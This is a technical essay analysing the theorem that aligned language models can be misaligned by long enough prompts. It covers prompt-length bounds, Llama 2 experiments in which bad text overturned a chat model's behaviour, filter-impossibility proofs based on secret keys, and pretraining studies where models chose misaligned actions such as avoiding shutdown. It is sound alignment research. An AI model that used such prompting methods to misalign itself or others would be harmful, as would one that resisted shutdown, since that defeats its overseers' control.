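This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the model doesn't meet its conditions. Each *sentence* can be split into a good part and a bad part, with weights of 999,999 to 1, but the theorem requires a split of whole texts, in which one component generates each whole text. Suppose such a split existed, with weight α on an ill-behaved component P₋ that writes only bad sentences. P₋ would write n bad sentences in a row with probability 1, so the whole model would do so with probability at least α. The model's actual probability is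 10^(−6n), which is one in a trillion for two sentences and 10^(−60) for ten. Since α can't exceed 10^(−6n) for any n, it must be zero.

Allowing P₋ an occasional good sentence still doesn't make a positive α possible. Its expected score must stay below zero after every prompt, so each of its sentences must be bad with probability above one half. It then writes n bad sentences in a row with probability above 2^(−n), so α can be no larger than (2 × 10^(−6))^n, which also shrinks to zero as n grows.

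The theorem assumes that the model has a component that stays bad whatever text came before, and that bad text is evidence for that component. A model can have some chance of misbehaving at every step without meeting these assumptions.

### Bad streaks that never have to end

An ill-behaved component that writes only bad sentences exists if and only if the model, writing without a prompt, has a nonzero chance of producing only bad sentences forever. That chance is the largest possible value of α. The BEB paper doesn't give this test.

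This rules out any model with a fixed chance of recovering. Suppose a model writes a bad sentence one time in a million after a good one, but 99 times in 100 after a bad one. The probability of n bad sentences in a row is 10^(−6) × 0.99^(n−1), which shrinks to zero as n grows. A component that sometimes writes good sentences doesn't work either. It would have to follow more than half of its good sentences with a bad one, and the model does that only one time in a million.

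Yet prompting this model with one bad sentence raises the chance that its next sentence is bad from one in a million to 99 percent. A model that doesn't meet the theorem's conditions can therefore be as easy to misalign as one that does.

Wolf and colleagues justify the mixture by sorting the sources of the training text into two groups, but the worse group may not meet the condition on γ. Even a hostile forum has some polite threads, and after ten polite posts the next one will probably be polite too. The forum's expected score after those posts is above zero, which breaks the condition. A narrower component, containing only the threads that are hostile throughout, could meet the condition but would have a smaller α.

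Alignment training can also break the condition. Suppose P₋ writes a bad reply nine times in ten, and RLHF reaches its KL-penalized optimum separately for the reply to every possible prompt, with a reward difference of 1 between good and bad replies and λ = 0.1. Even if a prompt gives P₋ all the weight, training has cut the odds of a bad reply from 9:1 to about 1:2,400, and a longer prompt can't change that. If P₋ writes *only* bad replies, training has no good replies in P₋ to favor, and the attacker needs just 10 extra nats to suppress the good replies from P₊, which is one more sentence when β is 10. But real training doesn't cover every prompt, and it could easily miss prompts that contain long passages of bad text.

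Wolf and colleagues also looked for signs of the two components inside Llama models. They took good and bad statements for each of 100 behaviors, recorded the models' internal state at the last token, and trained a classifier to separate the two kinds. Its average accuracy was about 95 percent for both the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models. They argue that if good and bad statements form separate clusters like this, one can split the model's next-token distribution into a bad part and a remainder.

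The accuracy shows that the models can distinguish good statements from bad ones. But splitting each next-token distribution into good and bad parts does not split the distribution over whole texts. The one-in-a-million model has a perfect split at every step, yet no prompt affects the model. The argument also has a technical flaw, since its formula for the bad part can give a token a negative probability.

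### When each bad sentence adds less evidence

The condition on β must hold no matter how long the text already is. This is a strong assumption, because the tenth insult in a row is weaker evidence about the writer than the first. In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues relax it by letting the evidence from each new sentence shrink as β/|s|^η, where |s| is the number of sentences so far and η is below 1. The total evidence still grows without limit, so a long enough prompt still works.

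The table shows how fading changes the prompt length. The prompt has to provide 23.7 nats, the total for ln 1/α = 20 and ε = 0.1, but β is now 1 instead of 10.

| Evidence from the kth sentence (nats) | Total after n sentences | Sentences needed for 23.7 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n | 24 |
| 1/√k | roughly 2√n | 158 |
| 1/k | roughly ln n | about 11 billion |
| 1/k² | never above 1.65 | no number is enough |

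In the last row, the ill-behaved component can't overtake a well-behaved one that starts 20 nats ahead, but the model still isn't safe. If further bad text no longer distinguishes the components, they must be generating nearly the same text. The ill-behaved component is still generating bad sentences at that point, so the well-behaved one must be too.

A short calculation, which isn't in the BEB paper, makes this precise. The model gives every text at least α times the probability that P₋ gives it, so no text can favor P₋ over the whole model by more than ln 1/α nats. Over n sentences, the KL divergence of P₋ from the model therefore averages at most (ln 1/α)/n per sentence. It follows that after some prompt of fewer than n sentences, the divergence is no larger than this average. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, two distributions with a KL divergence of D have expected scores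 that differ by at most √(2D) on the scale from −1 to +1. After that prompt, the model's score is therefore within

√(2 × ln(1/α) / n)

of the ill-behaved component's score. With ln 1/α at 20, some prompt of fewer than 4,000 sentences brings the model's expected score to γ + 0.1 or lower. At 20 tokens per sentence, that is less than 80,000 tokens, which fits in the context windows of many recent models.

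This argument doesn't use β. Distinguishability can shorten the misaligning prompt from a few thousand sentences to a few, but such a prompt exists without it. The conclusion needs only a component that has a fixed share of all texts and stays bad after every prompt. The first reason to doubt that the theorem applies to real models is therefore that they may not have such a component, rather than that bad text may stop providing evidence.

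### Single sentences and finite windows

The scoring function B scores each sentence without the text before it. "Yes, that's safe" gets the same score whether the question was about drinking tap water or about mixing two medicines. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that real behavior can be ambiguous and that its score may depend on the length of text considered. They reply that the theory can use paragraphs instead of sentences throughout, which changes α and β but not the proofs. Scoring paragraphs would catch more harm, but it would still miss harm that someone assembles from several acceptable answers. *Position* (2024), a conference paper on the limits of censoring language models, calls this a compositional threat.

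The theory also allows texts of any length, whereas real models have a finite context window. In a footnote, Wolf and colleagues say the theory can be restricted to texts that fit in the window. Suppose the one-in-a-million model's window holds 1,000 sentences. The chance of filling it with bad ones is 10^(−6,000), which is greater than zero, so under this restriction the model has a valid mixture with α = 10^(−6,000). But the ill-behaved component starts about 13,800 nats behind, and each bad sentence makes up only about 13.8, so the theorem's prompt would be slightly longer than 1,000 sentences and wouldn't fit in the window.

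The same is true of any model that gives every token some probability. Over a finite window, such a model always has a component that only misbehaves, with a weight above zero. We therefore learn almost nothing from nonzero probability alone, because the prompt fits in the window only if α is large enough. If Wolf and colleagues' estimates from Llama models are roughly right, a prompt of a few sentences is enough, and it fits.

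### Text the model did not write

In BEB, the user's text counts as evidence in the same way as the model's own. This is reasonable for a base model, which continues a document that might have a single author. But a chat model receives markers that separate the user's messages from its replies, and a rude message from a user is mainly evidence about the user.

Suppose the user is rude in 10 percent of conversations with a polite assistant and in 20 percent of conversations with a rude one. A rude message then only doubles the odds that the assistant is rude, which is about 0.7 nats of evidence. Making up a deficit of 20 nats would take 29 such messages if each provided as much evidence as the first, but further rude messages from the same user would provide much less.

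The theorem avoids this difficulty by drawing its prompt from P₋ itself, but nobody has access to P₋. Wolf and colleagues reply that any text will do if it is far more likely under P₋ than under P₊, and that a model fine-tuned on bad statements can stand in for P₋. In their experiments with such a fine-tuned model, bad text misaligned a Llama 2 chat model in one format but not in another. Under the theory, the text in the second format was clearly bad but provided too little evidence for the chat model's own ill-behaved component. So how bad a prompt sounds is a poor guide to how far it shifts the odds toward that component.

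### What would prove that better alignment requires longer prompts

The theorem gives only a prompt length that is sufficient to reverse a model's alignment. That length can grow while the shortest successful prompt stays the same, so the theorem does not show that better aligned models need longer prompts, although Wolf and colleagues say in their discussion that they have shown this.

Wolf and colleagues don't derive a minimum length, but with a limit on the evidence per sentence it takes only a few lines. Suppose that no sentence, after any text, can shift the log-odds toward the ill-behaved component by more than M nats. A prompt of n sentences then shifts them by at most nM. The component starts ln((1 − α)/α) nats behind, so it can't reach even odds unless

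n ≥ ln((1 − α)/α) / M

If the deficit is 20 nats and M is 18, reaching even odds takes at least two sentences. If training increases the deficit to 40 nats and leaves M unchanged, reaching even odds takes at least three, and in this sense better alignment does require a longer prompt. But if training also raises M to 40, one sentence could be enough.

The minimum is useful only if M is small, which we have little reason to expect. A sentence can be any length, so M might have no limit. A limit per token would be more useful. If no token could provide more than 2 nats, making up a deficit of 20 nats would take at least ten tokens. The experiments by Wolf and colleagues estimate averages and variances, and we can't tell from these how much evidence the most effective token or sentence provides.

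Even a small M would guarantee only that the ill-behaved component stays unlikely. The well-behaved component can write bad sentences too, for instance when a user asks it to translate an insult. BEB requires P₋ to stay bad after every prompt but doesn't require P₊ to stay good. Guaranteeing that short prompts are safe would mean also requiring P₊ to stay good, which is close to assuming that the model is already aligned.

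### Impossibility results without the mixture

Other researchers have proved limits on alignment and filtering without splitting a model into good and bad components. *Mission Impossible* (2024) uses the PAC ("probably approximately correct") framework from learning theory, and treats alignment as a step that turns one probability distribution over whole language models into another. It describes a typical jailbreak as one where the aligned model responds safely to a direct request, and an attacker keeps the harmful subject but changes the rest of the query until the response is harmful. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, an attacker still has some way to jailbreak the aligned model.

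This is another persistence result that depends on its assumptions. The framework can't describe in detail what alignment does to the distribution, so the paper defines alignment by its goal. The one-in-a-million model shows why any such proof needs an assumption that links the query to the output. Without one, a model could respond the same way to every query.

*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) asks whether neural networks are surjective, meaning that every possible output has some input that produces it. Some simple networks aren't. For example, if the last step adds up nonnegative numbers with positive weights, the output can never be negative. The paper proves that such failures are not rare in two common types of small network. It also proves that, for a prompt of any fixed length, a stack of transformer layers can't produce every possible pair of first and second outputs.

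This result doesn't conflict with BEB, because it is about exact outputs, while in BEB the attacker only has to bring down the average score. An attacker who wants dangerous advice doesn't need one particular wording, and a model that can't produce some pairs of outputs may still produce thousands of harmful answers.

The BEB theorems don't consider a filter that checks prompts before they reach the model. Such a filter could often catch the theorem's openly bad prompt, but *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that filters have limits too. For any sufficiently random source of innocent prompts, there is a language model and a source of malicious prompts that share a secret key. The malicious prompts get harmful output from the model, and no filter that runs in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some power of the prompt's length) can tell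 them from the innocent ones. Like most of cryptography, the proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

A second version replaces the secret key with a public one, so the attacker doesn't have to share a secret with the model. It relies on the stronger assumption that public-key encryption exists, but a single model then works for every sufficiently random source of innocent prompts. Both versions prove only that *some* model has this weakness, not that an ordinary chatbot has it or that alignment training creates it.

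A developer could also check the model's output. *Position* argues that censoring outputs by their meaning can be regarded as an undecidable problem, which means that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. For example, no algorithm can determine for every computer program what it will eventually do. This rules out a perfect filter, but a developer could still use one that blocks every program it can't verify. That filter would never let a harmful program through, although it would also block many harmless ones.

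## Measurements in Llama 2 and the conjecture that alignment training shortens the prompt

The prompt length that Theorem 1 requires depends on the prior weight α and the distinguishability β. Neither can be measured directly, so Wolf and colleagues estimated them for Llama 2 13B chat, a 13-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to be a helpful and harmless assistant. They then ran a similar experiment on its base model, Llama 2 13B. The comparison is their only evidence on the sharpening claim, and it led them to conjecture that RLHF makes bad behavior rarer but easier to reach with a prompt.

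### A stand-in for the ill-behaved component

Wolf and colleagues used a copy of the model, fine-tuned to behave badly, as a stand-in for the ill-behaved component. Their data came from the test questions of Perez and colleagues, which include 500 desirable and 500 undesirable statements for each of more than 100 behaviors. They fine-tuned the copy on 450 of the undesirable statements for one behavior, joined in groups of three so that the copy would keep up the behavior over a longer text. The full experiments cover two behaviors, agreeableness and anti-immigration views.

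To check this method, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned pairs of Llama models, one on good statements and one on bad, and classified each statement by which model gave it the higher probability. Accuracy was typically above 95 percent, but only 80 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model on the desire to acquire data. So the stand-ins do learn the difference between good and bad statements, but it is less clear that they resemble anything already inside the chat model. Wolf and colleagues argue that they should, provided the chat model's original training text contained something like the fine-tuning data.

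To estimate β, they generated a text with the stand-in, sampled 64 eight-token continuations, and averaged the log-likelihood ratio between the stand-in and the unmodified chat model, which served as the well-behaved component. For agreeableness, the average over ten sampled texts stayed above roughly 20 nats at every length they tried, so they put β at about 20. For anti-immigration views, β was a little more than half that. The variance, estimated from 30 texts, grew by about 50 per sentence, which they used as σ².

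The value of 30 for β′, the upper limit that Theorem 2 uses for aligning prompts, comes from the same graph. It is a guess, because the graph shows the divergence over text from the stand-in, while Theorem 2 needs the divergence in the other direction, over text generated by the well-behaved component.

A β of 20 is surprisingly large. It means that eight tokens from the stand-in are typically hundreds of millions of times more likely under the stand-in than under the chat model. Part of this gap could come from the format of the statements rather than their badness, because a model fine-tuned only on short statements will tend to write short statements, where a chat model would answer, refuse or comment. A useful control would have been a chat model fine-tuned on *good* statements. If this model also differed from the original by nearly 20 nats, β would mostly be measuring the format.

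Wolf and colleagues also gave both models a neutral opening followed by a bad sentence. The divergence was lower during the neutral part and rose to about 20 after the bad sentence, so the bad sentence clearly affects the divergence. However, it also returns the text to the kind of statement the stand-in was trained on. They tested this with one opening, whereas Theorem 2 requires the result for every opening that ends in a bad sentence.

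### How the chat model gives way

The text that gave a β of 20 did not misalign the chat model, so for the next experiment Wolf and colleagues took text from a second stand-in, trained on statements laid out like a chat.

The theory predicts how the KL divergence of the ill-behaved component from the *whole* model should shrink as the prompt grows. Before any prompt, suppose that no other part of the model would write what this component writes. The model then gives each of the component's texts α times the probability that the component does, and the divergence is ln 1/α. After the theorem's prompt of n sentences, it is less than

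ln(1 + e^(ln 1/α − nβ))

This curve falls in nearly a straight line and then flattens just above zero. Its initial height gives an estimate of ln 1/α, and the slope of the straight part gives one of β.

For the chat model, a line fitted to the first three sentences gave a ratio of ln 1/α to β of 3, so the ill-behaved component's weight should equal the well-behaved component's after about three sentences. Wolf and colleagues put ln 1/α between 18 and 30 in their experiments, which implies a β between 6 and 10 here, well below the 20 from the other method. With β in that range and ε at 0.1, Theorem 1 requires about half a sentence more, because the prompt must also make the well-behaved component's weight negligible.

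They then examined the model's replies to ten prompts taken from the stand-in, each at least ten sentences long. They sampled 32 replies after each sentence of a prompt and labeled each reply good or bad by hand, based on its first sentence. After one sentence of prompt, every reply was good. The share of good replies then dropped at around the predicted prompt length.

Adding the default aligning prompt delayed the drop by about one sentence. This is consistent with Theorem 2 but is only weak evidence for it, because a much longer delay would also have been consistent. With the estimates above and a failure probability of 0.1, the theorem allows 3.6 extra sentences even for an aligning prompt of a single sentence.

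The agreement between predicted and observed length is also weaker evidence for a mixture than it looks. When the divergence of the stand-in from the chat model is close to zero, the two write nearly the same text, so the chat model must behave about as badly as the stand-in. The two measurements would therefore roughly agree for any model that picks up the style of its prompt, whether or not it is a mixture.

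The replies were of two kinds, some openly bad and others trying to avoid the bad behavior, which is a more specific sign of a mixture. If the model were gradually imitating its prompt, we would expect mildly disagreeable replies along the way. This gives the theory some support, though the evidence comes from ten prompts per behavior, and neither behavior involves dangerous information.

### The base model gives way sooner, but more gradually

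For the base model, Wolf and colleagues sampled 16 replies after each sentence of five prompts. Almost all the replies were bad or irrelevant, so the researchers tracked the share that were bad. Bad replies appeared after a single sentence. For both behaviors, the slope of the divergence curve gave a β of 1 to 2, about a fifth of the chat model's value.

Wolf and colleagues take this as a hint that RLHF lowers α but raises β. If so, each bad sentence in a prompt would have a larger effect after training than before.

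The layout of the text is one of several possible explanations for the fivefold difference in slope. The chat model's prompts resembled a chat, while the base model's were plain lines, because the chat layout has no special meaning for a base model. These experiments don't show how much of the difference comes from the layout and how much from the training.

The experiment that gave a β of 20 also used plain lines for both models. With plain lines, the chat model kept behaving well over the lengths tested, while the base model misbehaved almost at once. In the chat layout, the chat model still gave only good replies after one sentence, when the base model was already giving bad ones. So in both layouts the chat model at first needed more prompting than the base model, which is the opposite of sharpening.

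The curve's starting value limits its slope, because a KL divergence can't be negative. A curve that starts at 5 nats can fall by at most 5 nats in total, or an average of 1.7 nats per sentence over three sentences, however distinct the components are. A base model gives bad text more weight, so its curve should start lower. Some of the fivefold difference may therefore reflect the base model's larger α, which would make the estimate of β too low.

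The base model's behavior changed smoothly, which is better evidence that its β is low, because with a high β the switch takes less than a sentence. But the curve is an average over five prompts, and five sudden switches at different points would also look smooth when averaged. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of RLHF, because Meta used both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF to make the chat model.

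If the fivefold difference is real, though, the chat model could be harder to misalign at first but easier to misalign completely. In the table, the base model's ill-behaved component starts 3 nats behind and gains 1.5 nats per sentence, while the chat model's starts 22.5 nats behind and gains 7.5 per sentence. The 3-nat figure is invented, and the others fit the estimates for the two models.

| Sentences in the prompt | Ill-behaved component's weight, base model | Ill-behaved component's weight, chat model |
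|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.00000002% |
| 1 | 18% | 0.00003% |
| 2 | 50% | 0.06% |
| 3 | 82% | 50% |
| 4 | 95% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 99% | nearly 100% |

The curves cross after 3.25 sentences, at a weight of 87 percent. An attacker who accepts a bad reply half the time needs two sentences for the base model and three for the chat model. But an attacker who wants bad replies 99 percent of the time needs about five sentences for the base model and fewer than four for the chat model. So whether training has made the behavior easier to reach depends on how often the attacker wants it to occur.

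### When training shortens the guaranteed prompt

The length in Theorem 1 can be written as

k = (ln 1/α + ln 4/ε) / β

where ε is the remaining distance from the ill-behaved component's score. Comparing this length before and after training gives the condition for a shorter guaranteed prompt:

β after / β before > (ln 1/α after + ln 4/ε) / (ln 1/α before + ln 4/ε)

So β has to grow by a larger factor than the *sum* of ln 1/α and ln 4/ε does. The second term can change whether training shortens the prompt. With ε at 0.1 it is 3.7, which is substantial next to the small ln 1/α of a base model. The next table uses invented values for a base model and two possible results of training it.

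| | ln 1/α | β | Sentences to reach even odds | Guaranteed length for ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5 | 4 | 1.25 | 2.2 |
| After training, first case | 30 | 20 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| After training, second case | 50 | 20 | 2.5 | 2.7 |

In the first case, ln 1/α grows sixfold and β only fivefold, so the attacker needs a slightly longer prompt to reach even odds. The guaranteed prompt is shorter, however, because the sum ln 1/α + ln 4/ε grows by a factor of only 3.9, less than β does. In the second case, the sum grows by a factor of 6.2, so the guaranteed prompt is longer too. If β rises fivefold, the guaranteed length stays the same when ln 1/α rises from 5 to 39.8. The ill-behaved component's weight could therefore fall from about 1 in 150 to about 1 in 185 quadrillion without lengthening the guaranteed prompt.

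Training could also shorten the guaranteed prompt without affecting the shortest one that works, or the reverse.

Wolf and colleagues suggest that the conjecture might explain why Perez and colleagues found that some unwanted answers became more common with RLHF. This seems unlikely, because those tests asked a single question without first giving the model several sentences of bad text. With so little evidence in the prompt, the model's behavior should depend mainly on α. Under the conjecture, RLHF lowers α, so unwanted answers should become less common in such tests.

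### What the KL penalty does to the two components

To see whether RLHF should change β at all, one can work out what it aims for. With a KL penalty, it looks for the distribution π that maximizes

average reward − λ × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the model before this training. The optimum is the one that Korbak and colleagues describe. For an output y with reward r(y), it is

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / λ) / Z

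*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) includes a short proof. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives r(y) = λ ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + λ ln Z. If one substitutes this for the reward, the quantity to maximize becomes

λ ln Z − λ × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every π. The KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimum. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives the same formula, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows.

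This optimum never reduces a probability to zero, which is bad for removing unwanted behavior. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) treats the same property as a benefit because it stops a model from collapsing onto a few outputs.

Now let the starting model be a mixture of an ill-behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved one P₊. Suppose that no complete text could come from both, that every text from P₋ earns the reward r₋, and that every text from P₊ earns the higher reward r₊. The optimum is then proportional to

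α exp(r₋/λ) P₋(y) + (1 − α) exp(r₊/λ) P₊(y)

This is a mixture of the same two components with new weights. The log-odds of the ill-behaved component have fallen by (r₊ − r₋)/λ. β is unchanged because P₋ and P₊ are unchanged.

The KL penalty explains why the optimum leaves the components unchanged. For a model that chooses among several good and several bad answers, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) splits the KL divergence into three parts: the change in the total share of bad answers, changes among the good answers, and changes among the bad ones. If all good answers earn one reward and all bad answers another, changing the relative shares of answers within a group increases the penalty without increasing the reward.

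So a reward that only separates good from bad makes the theorem's prompt longer. The base model in the table above has ln 1/α at 5 and β at 4. A reward gap of 2.5 with λ at 0.1 moves the log-odds by 25 nats, which raises ln 1/α to 30. Because β is still 4, the guaranteed length rises from 2.2 sentences to 8.4. In the table, the length fell to 1.7 sentences only because β also rose to 20. The conjecture therefore requires training that changes the components themselves.

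### How close real training comes to the optimum

Real reinforcement learning may be far from this optimum. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculate the most that average reward can rise for a given penalty. The increase at the optimum is λ times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the original and trained models. They show how to estimate this limit before training, using only samples from the original model.

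They then compared the limit with the reward that two common reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, gained on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and giving safe replies to prompts designed to elicit harmful ones. Both algorithms gained much less reward than the limit allowed for the same KL divergence, even after an extensive search for good settings. Best-of-n sampling came close to the limit. The formula (r₊ − r₋)/λ is therefore a poor estimate of how much RLHF lowers the log-odds of bad behavior in practice.

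Their result also suggests why very rare behavior is hard to train away. Suppose every reply is either good or bad, and each kind has a fixed reward. The gain in average reward is then the drop in the probability of bad replies times the difference between the two rewards. If that difference is 1, reducing bad replies from 10 percent to 1 in 1,000 gains 0.099, and reducing them further to 1 in a billion gains less than 0.001. But the second reduction lowers the log-odds by 13.8 nats, compared with 4.7 for the first, so it lengthens the theorem's prompt far more. A training run could therefore leave α well above its value at the optimum without a noticeable loss of reward.

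If the reward model has errors, training can also make some bad behavior more common in ordinary use, with no prompt to bring it out. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that, at the optimum, an error multiplies a reply's probability relative to correctly rated replies by exp(error/λ). If λ is 0.1 and the reward model overrates one kind of bad reply by 0.5, that reply's relative probability is 148 times what it should be. A stronger penalty (a larger λ) reduces this effect, but it also makes training less effective at suppressing the bad replies that the reward model rates correctly.

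### Training that makes the components more distinct

Whether β rises depends on which component training changes. Suppose the well-behaved component produces a rude sentence 10 percent of the time and the ill-behaved one 90 percent of the time, independently of what came before. Each rude sentence then gives 2.2 nats of evidence for the ill-behaved component. The average over all of the ill-behaved component's sentences, including polite ones, is the KL divergence, 1.8 nats per sentence.

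Training now makes the well-behaved component rude only once in 1,000 sentences and leaves the ill-behaved component unchanged. This could happen if the ill-behaved component almost never appears in the samples that receive a reward. Because the well-behaved component is so rarely rude, one rude sentence gives 6.8 nats of evidence against it, and the divergence rises to 5.9 nats. For the divergence to reach five times its original value, the well-behaved component would have to be rude only about once in 25,000 sentences.

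If training had lowered the odds of a rude sentence by the same factor of 111 in the ill-behaved component, the divergence would have fallen to about 0.25 nats rather than risen. That component would be rude just 7.5 percent of the time. It would no longer be ill-behaved in the theorem's sense, so a prompt that brought it out would do little harm.

A reward for stock phrases could raise β even at the exact optimum. Suppose raters like a particular wording for refusals, and only the well-behaved component uses it. Training makes that component more likely to use the favored wording and less likely to write anything else, including sentences that both components write. Those shared sentences then become evidence for the ill-behaved component, even though that component hasn't changed. A chatbot with a recognizable style could therefore be easier to move out of character than one that writes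 like many different people, because almost any departure from the style would be evidence against the trained character.

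## Tests of whether training changes only the odds between characters

Changing only the odds between characters lowers α and leaves β unchanged. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that alignment training can shorten the prompt, but this is possible only if training also changes the characters themselves. Later experiments by other groups provide evidence on whether it does.

### How quickly examples bring a behavior back

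Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a formula that can tell these two kinds of change apart. It predicts how likely a model is to give a certain kind of answer after n examples of it in the prompt:

p(n) = [ρ P^(Kn+1) + ρ′ Q^(Kn+1)] / [ρ P^(Kn) + ρ′ Q^(Kn)]

ρ is the prior weight of the behavior that the examples demonstrate, and P is the probability of such an answer under that behavior. ρ′ and Q are the same quantities for everything else the model might be doing. (Arora and colleagues use plus and minus signs, which would clash with BEB's.) K lets one example count for more or less than one full Bayesian update. Each example multiplies the odds of the demonstrated behavior by (P/Q)^K, so ρ corresponds to α, and K ln(P/Q) corresponds to β.

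The table gives the probability of a bad answer in an invented case with P = 0.8 and K = 0.25. In the base model, the odds of the bad behavior start at 1 to 16, and each example doubles them because Q is 0.05. Training cuts the starting odds to 1 to 1,024. In the last column, it also cuts Q to about 0.003, so each example multiplies the odds by four.

| Examples in the prompt | Base model | Training changes only the odds | Training also lowers Q |
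|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 5% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 55% | 7% | 40% |
| 10 | 79% | 43% | 80% |
| 15 | 80% | 78% | 80% |

When training changes only the odds, the curve moves six examples to the right and keeps its shape. A steeper curve means training has changed more than the odds, and the trained model can then catch up with the base model.

Arora and colleagues first tried the formula on small GPT-2-type networks trained on symbols from five random processes in equal shares. The fitted priors should therefore have been equal, and they were roughly equal, though noisy. When they fitted the formula to the first 5 percent of each curve, it predicted the rest with an average error of 4.9 percent of the mean probability, compared with 6.2 to 11.4 percent for three rival formulas with no Bayesian basis. But all four formulas did about equally well when fitted to whole curves.

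They then fine-tuned the networks on text from only one of the five processes, as a simple model of training that favors one character. A small amount of this strongly shifted the prior toward the favored process but left the networks' knowledge of each process largely unchanged. Larger networks needed more fine-tuning before examples stopped bringing back the other processes. DPO, the preference training that Roger also used, lowered the networks' accuracy on every process, even the favored one, and with enough of it none of the formulas fitted well. Reweighting describes light supervised fine-tuning much better than it describes DPO.

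Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with its instruction-tuned version, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They filled prompts with examples of either harmful answers, based on the HarmBench benchmark, or unwanted answers to three personality tests. The Instruct model started with a lower prior probability for all of these behaviors, but enough examples still brought them back. The researchers conclude that alignment training had made harmful behavior less likely at the start but no harder to learn from examples.

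This is good evidence of persistence. Taken literally, it is also evidence against sharpening, because a lower prior and an unchanged learning rate mean that a user needs more examples. The curves do not fully fit that reading, however. The Instruct model learned better from examples overall, as it might under sharpening, but not on HarmBench, the one test of harmful answers. A model that follows examples of every kind more closely would also pick up unwanted answers faster, even if those answers had no special link to their opposites.

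The claim that only the prior changed depends on the fitted formula, and other formulas fit real models about equally well. Across seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the formula's average error was 16.3 percent, and the alternatives' errors ranged from 16.0 to 16.8 percent. Arora and colleagues therefore say that a Bayesian reading is compatible with the behavior of language models, but don't claim to have proved that the models are Bayesian learners.

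### Adding text about good and bad AI systems

Nardo argues that describing a good character also specifies its opposite. If so, more pretraining text about well-behaved AI systems should make the badly behaved kind easier to reach. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) changed this text in *Alignment Pretraining* and measured how models behave by default.

Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they removed most writing about AI, along with negative portrayals of non-human minds such as HAL 9000. They trained others on ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AI systems that face a high-stakes decision and take either the bad option or the good one. They added these documents either throughout pretraining, at about 1 percent of the text, or only in a short final stage.

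Tice and colleagues then told each base model in its prompt that it was an AI, and had it choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in 4,174 scenarios. The misaligned action always had some practical appeal, such as avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered 2,671 of the scenarios, and the researchers held back the other 1,503 as a check. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action.

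| Pretraining text | Scenarios the documents covered | Scenarios held back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI systems added throughout | 51% | 40% |
| Bad AI systems added at the end | 74% | 68% |
| Good AI systems added throughout | 9% | 6% |
| Good AI systems added at the end | 1% | 1% |

Training on text about good AI systems lowered the rate of bad choices by a large factor, even in scenarios that no document covered. The documents also explained why the AI had rejected the bad option, so the models were trained on descriptions of both behaviors. If clear descriptions of both were enough to bring out the opposite character, these models should have shown it.

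Removing text about AI helped less than adding good examples. This partly answers the commenters under Nardo's post who wanted to remove fiction from the training text, although this filter removed much more than fiction.

Tice and colleagues tried public-domain novels rewritten to include a good AI system, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, but these were much less effective than the targeted documents. One possible reason is that most of a novel is plot and scenery. Another is that the targeted documents closely resembled the test scenarios, which would also make the drop to 9 percent less impressive.

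The advantage of the good text remained after alignment training. Both models received the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and both were prompted to act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The model with good text throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model with ordinary text.

Some results went the other way. After alignment training, and without that prompt, the model whose pretraining data included text about bad AI systems throughout chose the misaligned action 27 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for later training to target. But when they added the bad text only in roughly the last tenth of pretraining, the rate after alignment training was 45 percent, so the reversal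 isn't a general rule.

Alignment training also slightly raised the rate of bad choices in the model trained on good text throughout. Tice and colleagues attribute this to their safety examples, which mostly concerned toxic content and dangerous requests, while the scenarios were about deception and power-seeking. A hidden character isn't needed to explain a small rise from a very low starting rate.

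These figures all measure default behavior. They show that the prior weight of bad behavior can fall substantially, but not how much prompting it then takes to bring that behavior out. A character hiding the opposite values would also pick the aligned option in a plain two-choice test.

### A good character built in from the start

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) measured resistance to jailbreaks in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They added a good character to the pretraining text by having a language model comment in the first person on about 10 percent of the documents, guided by a list of values called a constitution. A special marker before each comment signaled the change of speaker. Later fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations in the same voice tied this character to the chatbot.

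Their larger models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens. Some were trained on the comments throughout pretraining, some only in its last stage, some in both, and some not at all. Every version trained on the comments resisted jailbreaks better than the versions that weren't, on average across eight benchmarks. So building in a good character made bad behavior harder to bring out, contrary to Nardo's argument. But this doesn't settle the sharpening claim, because every model compared had already been through alignment training, so the comparison can't show what that training does to a given base model.

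Timing mattered differently than it did for Tice and colleagues. Comments in the last stage alone were enough to make models resist jailbreaks, but on moral dilemmas about AI risk, only comments throughout pretraining helped, cutting risky choices by about 18 percentage points. In the smaller model that Minder and colleagues tried, with 1.7 billion parameters, the reduction was about 2 points.

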